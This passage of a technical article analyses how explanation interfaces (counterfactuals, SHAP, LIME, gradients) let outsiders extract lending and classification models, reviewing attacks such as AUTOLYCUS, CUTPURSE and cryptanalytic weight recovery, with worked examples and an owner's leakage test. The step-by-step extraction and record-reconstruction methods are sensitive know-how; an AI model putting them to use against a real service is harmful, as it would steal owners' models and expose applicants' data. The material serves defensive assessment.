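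The number of requests grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the size of the forest added about 30%. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the trees, which is surely right, but COMPAS is an unusually favourable case. It has only five features, three yes-or-no and two whole-number, which limits how many kinds of offender even a huge forest can distinguish. Because the attack makes at least one request for each box, the forest with 9,151 nodes must reduce to fewer than 150 boxes. A forest trained on 40 features could have vastly more, and the experiments do not include one. The reported tests also omit boosted trees, the other common kind of ensemble, although the theory covers them.

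### Would a real service answer these queries?

The researchers sent all of these requests to OCEAN, an exact solver running on their own computers. Magara and colleagues object that the attack needs the nearest counterfactual within a chosen box, which they say deployed services rarely offer. They don't present a survey to support this, but the commercial products described earlier return no counterfactuals at all.

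The objection is right about current services, but the feature it describes is plausible. An applicant may reasonably ask what would get the loan approved if their income stayed the same and they could save at most $5,000 more. Limits like these define a box. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents exact solvers that accept such limits for forests and boosted trees, and tests them on ten datasets. A service provides what the attack needs if it lets each caller enter their own limits, but if the lender fixes them for everyone, the outsider cannot steer the search.

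Exact answers are also becoming faster to compute. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) converts a forest into an equivalent set of labelled boxes in advance, then answers each request by looking up the nearest box with a different label, which is fast enough for interactive use. The service therefore holds in memory the map that the outsider wants to reconstruct.

An outsider who can't choose a box can still learn a tree's splits but has trouble proving that none are missing. In the first example, a request at (0.5, 0.2) would return (0.5, 0.4), on a boundary the outsider already knows. This would prove only that there is no other decision inside a circle of radius 0.2 around the submitted point. Such circles can't fill a rectangle right up to its edges, so gaps always remain. If the service minimised the largest single change, the circles would be squares, and three of them, with sides of up to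 0.4, would cover the whole region. A distance measure that protects a linear model can therefore make a tree easier to certify, although the number of squares (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) would soon become impractical with more features.

Many existing tools do not return exact counterfactuals. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that many rely on heuristic search or distance optimisation. For the loan model, a heuristic might return (1.3, 0.6, 0.7), which scores 1.1. The outsider would then infer weights in the ratio 3 : −4 : 7 and place the boundary too far into the approved region. To correct this, the outsider can run a binary search between the applicant and the counterfactual and collect d boundary points. At ten labels per point, this takes about as many requests as an attack without explanations, so for a linear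 model an inexact counterfactual provides little more than a first example of an approved applicant.

For a tree, suppose the service returns the counterfactual (0.5, 0.25) for the point (0.5, 0.5). The attack would cut at savings 0.25, where there is no split. Ten label queries between the two points would locate the true threshold to within about 0.0003, or pin it down exactly if the lender records savings in coarse enough units. If several features changed at once, the outsider could change them back one at a time to see which ones mattered. Khouna and colleagues report that their attack also works with counterfactuals that are not optimal. But a heuristic search can miss counterfactuals that exist, so the outsider loses the guarantee that the copy is equivalent, even if it is.

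In tests by Khouna and colleagues, the learning-based attacks usually produced better copies of trees and forests from DiCE's heuristic counterfactuals than from OCEAN's optimal ones, probably because DiCE's are more varied and do not all lie next to a decision boundary. Replacing an exact solver with a heuristic may therefore help an attacker who only needs an approximate copy, even though it makes exact recovery harder.

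An explanation that gives the applicant a stronger guarantee can reveal more about the model than an exact counterfactual does. Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that hold for a whole region of inputs, listing which features must change, which must stay the same, and which are free to vary. In one of their examples, a model with three yes-or-no features says yes if the third is true or the first two both are. Someone with only the first feature gets a no. An ordinary counterfactual would give one input that gets a yes. An explanation that the third feature guarantees a yes, whatever the other two are, gives an outsider the model's output on four of the eight possible inputs.

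## What LIME and SHAP values give away

The commercial services described earlier return feature attributions, not counterfactuals, so most model owners need to know what LIME or SHAP values reveal. Two responses with exact SHAP values can reveal an entire linear model. For other models, a ranking of features gave no systematic advantage in the tests by Magara and colleagues, but those tests did not use the attribution values themselves.

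### Solving the loan model from SHAP values

When SHAP leaves a feature out, it fills the gap with values from a set of background records, often taken from the training data. The average prediction over these records is the base value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is

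φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and mᵢ is the background average.

Suppose the average applicant has income 1, debt 0.5 and savings 0.5. The loan model gives this applicant a score of −0.4, which is the base value. If the service computes SHAP values on the score, two requests return the following:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Savings | Base value | Total (the score) |
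|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −0.4 | −4.9 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 2 | −4.5 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Each feature rose by one between the two requests, so the differences between the rows are the weights: 2, −3 and 6. The constant then follows from either score, as it did with the gradient.

The outsider does not need to know the background averages, because they cancel in the subtraction, and can work them out afterwards. A savings value of −3 with a weight of 6 means that the applicant is half a unit below average, so average savings are 0.5. The explanation therefore also reveals information about the lender's customers.

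Reconstructing this model from scores alone would take four requests, and a model with 50 features would take 51. With SHAP values, two requests are enough for either model. One is enough if the outsider already knows the averages and no feature in the request is at its average. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), income is at its average, so its SHAP value is zero whatever its weight.

Withholding the score makes no difference, because the base value and the SHAP values add up to it. If the service also withholds the base value, the outsider still gets the weights and can find the constant by locating one point on the decision boundary, which takes about ten label queries.

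### When the subtraction fails

In DataRobot's sample response, the SHAP values add up to a probability, not a score. The loan model is not linear on that scale, because the effect of savings on the probability depends on the other features. SHAP averages these different effects, so a feature's SHAP value no longer depends on that feature alone.

With the average applicant as the only background record, the values for (1, 1, 0) become 0, −0.148 and −0.246, and those for (2, 2, 1) become 0.293, −0.550 and 0.381. The differences between the two sets are no longer proportional to the weights. If they are scaled so that savings has a weight of 6, income gets 2.8 and debt −3.8, instead of 2 and −3. The outsider would do better to convert the probabilities back into scores and use four requests, as before.

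A curved model can still be easy to copy if it is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. Traditional credit scorecards, which award points for each answer, have this form. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP values recover such models if the method fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Each value is then the height of that feature's curve, measured from its background average. With 50 features, an outsider can move all of them through their ranges at the same time and get 20 points on every curve from 20 requests. With scores alone, the outsider would have to vary one feature at a time, which takes 951 requests. In the paper's test on a simple example, the values from Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, lay almost exactly on the curve.

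When features interact, SHAP divides their joint effect among them, so an outsider cannot work out each feature's part of the model from its SHAP value alone.

The way a service fills in missing features also matters. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only ones with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle what the model's output should be when some features are missing. Some versions of SHAP use the known features to fill in the missing ones, so if an applicant's income is high, they treat savings as probably high too. Suppose income and savings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, debt is unrelated to either, and the expected value of each rises linearly with the other. The subtraction then gives weights of 3, −3 and 5, because these versions attribute part of the effect of savings to income.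 The values still add up to the right score, so the outsider can use score queries instead.

Some services estimate SHAP values from a random sample of background records, which introduces another kind of error. If average savings are 0.50 in the first sample and 0.55 in the second, the second applicant's value for savings is 2.7 instead of 3, and the outsider computes a weight of 5.7 instead of 6. For a linear model, the outsider can reduce this error by choosing applicants whose savings differ more, because the sampling error is then divided by a larger difference. In a model with interactions, a larger difference also brings more of the model's curvature into the estimate.

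### How LIME compares bins

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed LIME's default method for tabular data. To explain the decision on one applicant, it goes through four steps:

1. Divide each feature's range into four bins, with edges at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create random records by picking a bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin.
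3. Get the model's prediction for each record, and give more weight to records that share more bins with the applicant.
4. Fit a linear regression to the predictions, using only whether each feature is in the applicant's bin.

Each coefficient therefore compares the applicant's bin with the other three. LIME reports it alongside the bin's edges, for example "savings up to 0.25".

Suppose savings in the loan model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant with no savings is in the lowest bin, where savings average 0.125. They average 0.625 across the other three bins, so the coefficient is 6 · (0.125 − 0.625) = −3. An applicant with savings of 0.2 is in the same bin and also gets −3, while the three higher bins give −1, 1 and 3. These values are for a very large sample, and random variation shifts them slightly in a smaller one.

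Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a LIME explanation depends only on which bins the applicant's values fall into, and that for a linear model the LIME coefficients are proportional to the model's weights. An outsider who can estimate the bin averages can divide the coefficient of −3 by −0.5 to recover the weight of 6. If the service explains the score, an outsider can therefore also reconstruct a linear model from LIME explanations, though with some error.

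LIME reveals less than SHAP in two respects. Its values need not add up to the prediction, so a service that returns them without the score keeps the score hidden. The values also don't change within a bin. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that the binning removes the obvious link between the explanation and the model's gradient. A developer can switch the binning off, so an owner should check the settings before relying on it. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2021 result that LIME without bins comes close to gradient-based explanations.

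LIME also gives a value of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that the model ignores. An outsider can use this to work out which features aren't worth varying. The inference can sometimes be wrong, because some settings also produce a zero for a feature that the model does use. Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts in LIME's explanations of decision trees that can mislead anyone reading them.

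### Using explanations to choose the next query

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) presents an attack that needs no algebra. The outsider starts with a few real records from each class, submits one, and receives a label and an explanation. The outsider then uses the explanation to choose which features to change, usually the three most important, and adds a new record to a queue for each change. The process repeats until the query budget runs out. A cap on records per class keeps common classes from dominating. Finally, the outsider trains a model of the same type as the target on all the records and labels.

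With LIME, the outsider moves a feature just past the edge of its bin. For a record that the target classified as "orange" in the Crop dataset, which matches soil and weather measurements to suitable crops, the attack changed the humidity from 91.71 to 88.49, just outside the bin LIME had reported. SHAP returns no bin edges, so the outsider has to choose a step size, such as one standard deviation.

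The tests covered six datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. The budgets ran up to 1,000 requests. Some of the best results were:

| Dataset | Target | Explanation | Requests | Fidelity | Requests an earlier attack needed for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | LIME | 10 | 100% | 246 |
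| Iris | Logistic regression | LIME | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Breast Cancer | Logistic regression | SHAP | 100 | 99.2% | Not reported |
| Adult | Logistic regression | SHAP | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult | Decision tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

These figures may make the explanations look more useful than they were. The researchers kept 15% of the 150 flowers in Iris for testing, so the 100% agreement covers only about 22 flowers. On Breast Cancer, a copy trained on five real records per class was already good before the outsider had sent any queries. The last column compares an approximate copy with an exact one, but 99.8% agreement would be enough for a lender's competitor.

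The attack did less well when many features mattered. On Nursery, a dataset with eight categorical features, average fidelity was about 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP. On Mushroom with SHAP, copies trained with extra requests were hardly better than copies trained without them, except for logistic regression. Varying too few features also lowered fidelity. In a test on logistic regression for Adult with LIME, changing only the most important feature gave 77% fidelity, and changing the top five gave 95%.

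Oksuz and co-authors also attacked small neural networks with one hidden layer. They copied the network trained on the Breast Cancer dataset almost perfectly with 100 requests, but on the Mushroom dataset, more requests with LIME did not bring the improvement they wanted.

On images, AUTOLYCUS failed altogether when LIME and SHAP treated every pixel as a separate feature. All the pixels then have about the same importance, and changing one rarely changes the class. This is a limit of the search method, and the experiments with saliency maps showed that an outsider can use an image explanation in other ways, such as training the copy to reproduce it.

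AUTOLYCUS compares its attack with a copy trained on the starting records alone and with published attacks that worked quite differently. The main gap is that it doesn't include the same search with the explanations removed, so the results don't show how much of the copy's fidelity came from the explanations.

### Taking the attack apart

Magara and colleagues ran that missing comparison before building their own attack, CUTPURSE. They replaced Iris with Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits each recorded as 16 pen coordinates, and kept the other five datasets and the five types of model, which gave 30 combinations. They trained ten targets for each combination, using different splits of the data. The budget was 100 requests for Breast Cancer and 1,000 for each of the other datasets.

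They first replaced the SHAP ranking with a random choice of features and left everything else unchanged. Compared with the random choice, the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). The LIME ranking gave a similar result, −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18).

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On Mushroom, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression. Magara and colleagues found no rule for predicting which targets a ranking makes easier to copy. The 30 combinations also share six datasets, so the intervals probably understate how much the result could vary on new data. An owner can conclude that rankings do not generally help this attack, but a ranking could still help an attacker copy a particular model.

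One plausible reason for the poor results is that the same few features keep ranking highest. The outsider then varies those features repeatedly and learns little about the others, as in the Adult test that changed only the most important feature.

LIME's bin edges were more useful. Magara and colleagues compared two versions of the attack that changed the same features by one unit, one starting from the edge of the bin and the other from the record's current value. Starting from the edge raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 15 to 41 points on Crop. Part of that gain is probably due to the weakness of the other version, since changing humidity from 91.71 to 92.71 produces almost the same record.

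But an outsider can find the edges without the service, because they are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data and do not depend on the model. In the loan example, the edges for savings are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, whatever weight the lender gives to savings. Magara and colleagues computed edges from the outsider's own records and repeated the attack on the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped. The service's edges were no better, with an average difference of −0.71 points. For logistic regression on Crop, edges computed from one record in each of the 17 classes raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges.

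The outsider's records have to be reasonably representative. When the outsider had records from only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits, the service's edges were better than the outsider's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. Even then, the outsider's edges were about 20 points better than having none. LIME can also place edges where the label tends to change, so those edges depend on labels. An outsider could reproduce their benefit too, using the target's answers for two starting records per class.

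### CUTPURSE without explanations

CUTPURSE combines edges from the outsider's own data with two other improvements. It creates up to 15 varied records by mixing or altering existing ones, so that the search does not stay close to where it began. It also runs the binary search for the boundary described earlier, with eight halvings for each pair of records. After that it changes features chosen at random. Averaged over all 30 combinations, the versions compare as follows:

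| What the outsider uses | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 68.8% |
| LIME's ranking, no bin edges | 69.6% |
| LIME's ranking and bin edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 76.3% |
| Random features, edges from the outsider's own data | 76.8% |
| The same, with varied records and boundary search (CUTPURSE) | 80.1% |

The fourth row bears most directly on the value of the explanation because it uses the same search as AUTOLYCUS. It shows that an outsider can gain 7.5 points of fidelity from a few quartiles, the same improvement that an auditor comparing only the first and third rows would attribute to LIME. CUTPURSE beats AUTOLYCUS by 3.8 points, mostly because its search is better.

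CUTPURSE's 7-point lead reported earlier applies to the four datasets with continuous features. On the two with only categories, it was behind by 2.5 points, since a category such as "type of employment" has no meaningful quartiles. For k-nearest neighbours on Nursery, fidelity fell from 81.5% to 71.0%. CUTPURSE can also do worse when few requests are allowed, because with 100 requests it may use more than half on the two extra steps.

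If a service stops returning bin edges, AUTOLYCUS becomes much weaker. On Crop, its fidelity for logistic regression drops from 80.4% to 39.5%. CUTPURSE is unaffected and reaches 91.6%, so removing the edges only stops an outsider who doesn't adapt.

The comparison assumes an outsider who has some real records from the same field and the model type and class probabilities mentioned earlier. Such an outsider could use the probabilities to do far better against some of these targets. Crop has seven features, and in the usual form of logistic regression, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the features. Eight requests with precise probabilities would therefore recover the model exactly, by the method used for the loan model. CUTPURSE used 1,000 and reached 91.6%, because it trains the copy on labels and uses the probabilities only to discard uncertain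 records. The experiment is informative about outsiders who learn mainly from labels, the kind AUTOLYCUS assumes, but it is a poor guide to the best attack on a service that returns probabilities.

### Using the numbers themselves

Both attacks use the size of a SHAP value only for sorting. Magara and colleagues acknowledge this and list setting the step size and dividing the query budget as untested uses. The subtraction at the start of this section is another. The SHAP values from two responses are enough to solve for the loan model, while their ranking would show only that savings matter most for one applicant and debt for the other.

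There is little published evidence on how much LIME and SHAP values reveal about a model. In the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, AUTOLYCUS is the only extraction study that uses LIME or SHAP on tabular data. The attacks that train a copy to reproduce attributions all deal with images or graphs.

For decision trees, SHAP values can reveal splits that neither the label nor the score shows. Take the earlier tree, which approves an applicant only if savings are above 0.4 and debt is at most 0.7. Let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let the background be a single approved applicant with debt 0.5 and savings 0.5. An applicant with savings of 0.2 is refused whatever their debt, so an outsider who varies the debt sees no change in the decision. The SHAP values do change:

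| Applicant | Output | SHAP value of debt | SHAP value of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 0.5, savings 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Debt 0.8, savings 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

SHAP also evaluates the tree for a mixture of the two records, with the applicant's debt and the background applicant's savings. For that mixture, a debt above 0.7 turns an approval into a refusal. The outsider can find this split by binary search on the value of debt, without first finding an applicant whom the lender approves. The method works only if errors in the SHAP values are smaller than the jump at the split, and in a large forest each jump may be tiny. None of the papers discussed here tests this method. A series of SHAP responses can show where along a feature's range the decision changes, although Magara and colleagues are right that a single response does not.

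A different attack uses the size of SHAP values to reconstruct a customer's data. According to the survey, *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) describes an outsider who submits their own records to learn how the features relate to the values, then obtains another customer's explanation and works backwards to that person's record. The researchers demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The calculation is simple for a linear model with exact values. Someone who has copied the loan model and sees a value of −3 for savings divides it by the weight of 6, adds the average of 0.5, and gets 0, which means the applicant has no savings.

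## Testing how much an explanation adds

An outsider who receives explanations may build an excellent copy that owes little to them. Oksuz and colleagues express added leakage, which they call marginal leakage, as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attack. The symbols after the bar are what the attack can use: the prediction o, the explanation e, the outsider's existing knowledge and data K, and the query budget Q. Suppose a copy built with counterfactuals agrees with the target on 94% of inputs, and a copy built without them, from the same records and the same number of requests, agrees on 91%. The added leakage is then three percentage points.

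The formula has the same A on both sides, which can mislead an auditor who takes it literally. An outsider who stopped receiving explanations would switch to whatever attack works best on predictions alone. An owner should therefore compare the best attack that uses the explanation with the best attack that doesn't. With this comparison, added leakage can't be negative, because an outsider can always ignore the explanation. A negative result, such as MEGEX's with SmoothGrad maps on CIFAR-10, means that the attack used the explanation badly.

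### A test an owner can run

Oksuz and colleagues list matched experiments of this kind among the gaps in the research. An owner can run one more easily than an academic, because the owner has the real target and can get its answer for any number of test inputs. The steps are:

1. Fix the target, the outsider's starting records, the architectures the outsider may try, and the largest budget.
2. List the responses to compare. These should include the label alone, the scores at the precision the service uses, and each of these with every explanation under consideration.
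3. For each response, run the best known attack that uses the explanation and the best one that ignores it.
4. Train a copy at several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests, and measure its fidelity on inputs that the attack has not used.
5. Repeat with different starting records and random seeds, then plot fidelity against requests, with one curve for each response.

A service that returns two kinds of explanation should also be tested with both together. For the loan model, the gradient of the probability and a counterfactual that changes only savings each reveal only part of the approval rule, but a single response containing both reveals all of it.

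The curves matter because a single budget can give the wrong impression. Suppose the test produces these results:

| Requests | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 96% |

The explanation adds ten points of fidelity at 100 requests but only one at 10,000. It also cuts the number of requests needed to reach 90% or 95% fidelity by a factor of ten. The ten-point gain is the relevant figure for an owner who can limit each customer to 100 requests. An owner who can't stop a customer from sending 10,000 has less to lose by returning the explanation.

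### The loan model under each interface

If the lender returns only labels, the outsider can fix income and debt and use a ten-request binary search to find the savings at which refusals turn into approvals. Three searches, with income and debt both at 0, with only income at 1, and with both at 1, give three boundary points. Taking the midpoint of each final range, the outsider gets

savings ≥ 0.6499 − 0.3330 · income + 0.5000 · debt

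The true numbers are 0.65, 1/3 and 1/2. If applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on each feature, this copy would disagree with the lender on about one applicant in 10,000. Three more requests, one for each search, halve the possible error in each threshold.

With scores, four requests are enough, one for each weight and one for the constant, b. Four simple applicants provide the equations:

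| Applicant | Equation |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | b = −3.9 |
| (1, 0, 0) | w₁ + b = −1.9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | w₂ + b = −6.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | w₃ + b = 2.1 |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others gives the weights 2, −3 and 6. Any four applicants whose equations are independent would work. Four applicants with the same income would not be enough, because the outsider could not separate the effect of income from the constant.

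The table below compares these solutions with the ones that use explanations, and gives figures for a linear model with 50 features. The counterfactual is the closest one in straight-line distance, and the SHAP values explain the score.

| What the service returns | Requests, 3 features | Requests, 50 features | What the outsider recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | About 30 | About 500 | The approval rule, approximately |
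| Label and counterfactual | 1 | 1 | The approval rule |
| Score | 4 | 51 | The whole formula |
| Score and SHAP values | 2 | 2 | The whole formula |
| Score and counterfactual | 1 | 1 | The whole formula |
| Score and gradient | 1 | 1 | The whole formula |

With 50 features, the same counterfactual saves an attacker about 499 requests if the service otherwise returns only a label, but only 50 if it already returns the score. How much information an explanation adds therefore depends as much on what else the service returns as on the explanation itself.

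### Computing the explanation from scores

An owner who returns precise scores may gain little by withholding a saliency map, because an outsider can use finite differences to calculate the gradient from d + 1 scores, nudging each of the d features in turn by a small amount ε.

For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), the loan service returns an approval probability of 0.00739154, which rises to 0.00743569 when savings increase by 0.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives an estimate of 0.04415 for the savings entry in the gradient. The true value is 0.04402.

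This works only if the service returns enough digits. Rounding to eight decimals, the fewest in DataRobot's sample responses, changes the estimated slope by at most 0.00001 when ε is 0.001. With two decimals, both probabilities become 0.01 and the slope appears to be zero. A larger ε reduces the effect of rounding on the estimate, but the model's slope may change over the longer distance.

Outsiders can produce substitutes for other explanations too. They can find boundary points by binary search instead of requesting counterfactuals, and they can run the open-source SHAP library on the service's scores, using their own background records. Oksuz and colleagues call such explanations "attacker-derived" and point out that switching off the explanation service doesn't prevent them.

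An outsider can therefore still compute a map that the service withholds, but this takes more requests, sometimes many more. For an image with 784 pixels, computing each gradient takes 785 scores. A customer limited to 1,000 requests could collect 1,000 maps from a service that returns them, but could compute only one from scores. The argument that explanations add little is also weaker when the service returns labels or heavily rounded scores, because the explanation may then contain the only precise numbers in the response.

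### Exact recovery without explanations

Cryptographers have developed attacks that recover a neural network's weights from scores or labels alone. They treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher, because ciphers and neural networks both alternate secret linear steps with known non-linear ones.

The attacks on scores start from a measurement that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, write as

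(f(x + εv) + f(x − εv) − 2f(x)) / ε

where v is a direction. The result is zero if the three inputs lie in the same cell, where f is linear. If x lies on a neuron's boundary, the result is the change in slope there, which is proportional to the size of the neuron's weight in direction v.

In the earlier network with two neurons, f(x) = max(x₁, 0) − 5 · max(0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂, 0), the point (0, 1) lies on the boundary of neuron 1. The score at that point is −4. With ε = 0.01, the scores on either side along x₁ are −4.02 and −3.97, so the formula gives 1. Along x₂ they are −4.04 and −3.96, so it gives 0. From these five scores, the outsider can recover the neuron's vector, (1, 0), except for its sign. For deeper networks, the outsider recovers the first layer, computes its outputs, and attacks the next layer the same way.

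According to *Navigating the Deep*, a 2020 attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about three million scores. The paper's own attack recovered most of two deeper networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, it stopped at the seventh layer. These attacks assume that the outsider knows the architecture, may submit any input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision. Shen and colleagues remove the first assumption by guessing a layer's width. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore not a dependable defence.

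An outsider who receives only labels can study the shape of the decision boundary, but can't see the slope of f. In a ReLU network, the boundary is flat within each cell and typically bends where a neuron switches on or off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how to measure the boundary's tilt. The outsider starts at a boundary point, nudges one feature, and uses binary search to find how far each feature, changed alone, must move to return to the boundary. At (1, 1, 0.817) in the loan model, after income rises by 0.1, the outsider can return by changing income by −0.1, debt by 0.067 or savings by −0.033. The reciprocals are −10, 15 and −30, in the ratio 2 : −3 : 6. To work out each neuron's weights in a neural network, the outsider compares the tilts on the two sides of a bend and combines the results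 from many bends.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed the first hard-label attack that in theory gives a functionally equivalent copy. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, report that this attack's running time grew exponentially and that its test networks had at most four hidden neurons. Their own attack runs in polynomial time, and they report using it to extract a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

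Carlini and colleagues obtained that last figure by attacking each layer as if they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also calculated the boundary's tilt from the target's own weights, which an outsider wouldn't have, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. Ito and colleagues say that an updated version of the paper includes a complete attack using only labels, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and weights chosen to make recovery easier.

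Ito and colleagues then used only labels to carry out the whole attack on trained networks. The networks classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

| Response | Network | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Eight hidden layers of 8, MNIST | About 300 million | Error of at most 0.003% on 75% of the input space |
| Scores | Eight hidden layers of 8, CIFAR-10 | About 930 million | Error of at most 0.04% on 74% of the input space |
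| Labels | Four hidden layers of 16, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | About 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% or 100% of random inputs |
| Labels | Six hidden layers of 16, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | About 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% or 99.7% of random inputs |

At 1,000 requests per second, 5.3 billion labels would take about two months and 106 billion more than three years. The networks are small, with about 7,000 to 25,000 parameters. Some networks may also be harder to attack. Ito and colleagues showed earlier, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), that a single neuron that is almost always on can block a label attack. Seeing such a neuron switch off becomes exponentially harder with depth, so they devised a way to recover its weights from the next layer instead. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a better way to find the signs of the weights.

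None of these papers measures how much gradients would reduce the number of requests needed to recover a deep network. If they reduced it by a factor of 30, as estimated earlier for one hidden layer, a recovery that takes 300 million scores would take ten million requests. That is still a lot, but an owner who relies on the difficulty of exact recovery should not assume that it stays as difficult once the service returns explanations.

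Training a copy with 95% fidelity takes much less effort than recovering the model exactly, so a test based only on cryptanalytic attacks would miss the more likely threat.

### Errors that distort the result

A flawed test can make an explanation look more or less revealing than it is:

| Flaw in the test | Measured added leakage |
|---|---|
| The copy without explanations comes from a weak attack or failed to train | Too high |
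| The attack with explanations also has a better search method | Too high |
| A response with thousands of numbers counts as one request, although the owner wants to compare information | Too high |
| Both outsiders receive scores, although the service would otherwise return only labels | Usually too low |
| The attack ignores useful parts of the explanation | Too low |
| The budget is so large that both copies are nearly perfect | Too low |
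| The test measures fidelity only on typical inputs, although the owner is worried about exact copies | Usually too low |

The first counterfactual experiments on Adult have the first flaw, because their baseline had probably learned to give everyone the same label. AUTOLYCUS has the second, because Magara and colleagues reproduced the benefit of LIME's bin edges without calling LIME.

The third flaw is harder to avoid, because the right unit depends on the question. For each neuron in the earlier network with 784 inputs, 53 gradients replaced about 1,700 scores, reducing the number of requests by a factor of about 30. But those gradients contain more than 41,000 numbers, 24 times as many as the scores. If the service limits or charges for requests, the number of requests is the relevant measure. If it lets a customer submit 1,000 records in a single request, the outsider can collect scores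 in bulk, and much of the apparent saving in requests disappears.

LIME and SHAP raise the opposite problem, because one request can make the service run the model many times. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they count external requests or internal runs. Counting the internal runs as the outsider's queries would understate the added leakage, since the outsider sends only one request.

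The choice of test inputs matters most when a model treats a few cases very differently. Suppose a decision tree has a rule that affects one applicant in 1,000. A copy that misses only this rule still has 99.9% fidelity on ordinary applicants, so a counterfactual that reveals the rule appears to add only 0.1 percentage points. For claims of functional equivalence, Oksuz and colleagues recommend also testing on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, as Khouna and colleagues did. Fidelity on ordinary applicants still matters most if the concern is a competitor who wants to start lending.

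Testing only on unusual inputs can also mislead. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, which looks nothing like the digits and clothing the targets were built to classify. Their attack missed some neurons that were on for at most 1% of noise inputs. Some of those neurons may be on much more often for real images, so the copies' fidelity on those images could be lower than the table suggests.

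### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of the papers discussed here documents anyone stealing a model through an explanation interface outside research. The survey by Oksuz and colleagues doesn't show how often this happens, because it included only studies that evaluate attacks, which would have excluded a company's report of a theft.

*Navigating the Deep* cites 2016 work in which Tramèr and co-authors copied logistic regression models and decision trees from deployed commercial services that returned precise confidence scores. The attack on SHAP values from Google, Microsoft and IBM services did use explanations, but it reconstructed customers' records, not the models.

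A successful theft might also leave few signs. The copy runs on the outsider's own machines, and Oksuz and colleagues note that an attack that makes few counterfactual requests can resemble ordinary use. An outsider who needs more requests can spread them across several accounts. Owners therefore can't assume that explanations are safe to return because no thefts have been reported.

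## What the law requires to be explained and what may stay secret

An owner who decides that explanations leak too much may still be legally required to give some. European and American law entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions about them, including refusals of credit. The law requires much less than a commercial explanation service returns. Each required explanation concerns one decision about one real person, whereas most of the attacks above depend on inputs that the outsider chooses.

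### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a machine alone may make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

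Buying scores from another company doesn't exempt a lender from these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A business that only sells scores can therefore be required to provide the explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the logic, the firm sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It claimed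 the rest was a trade secret.

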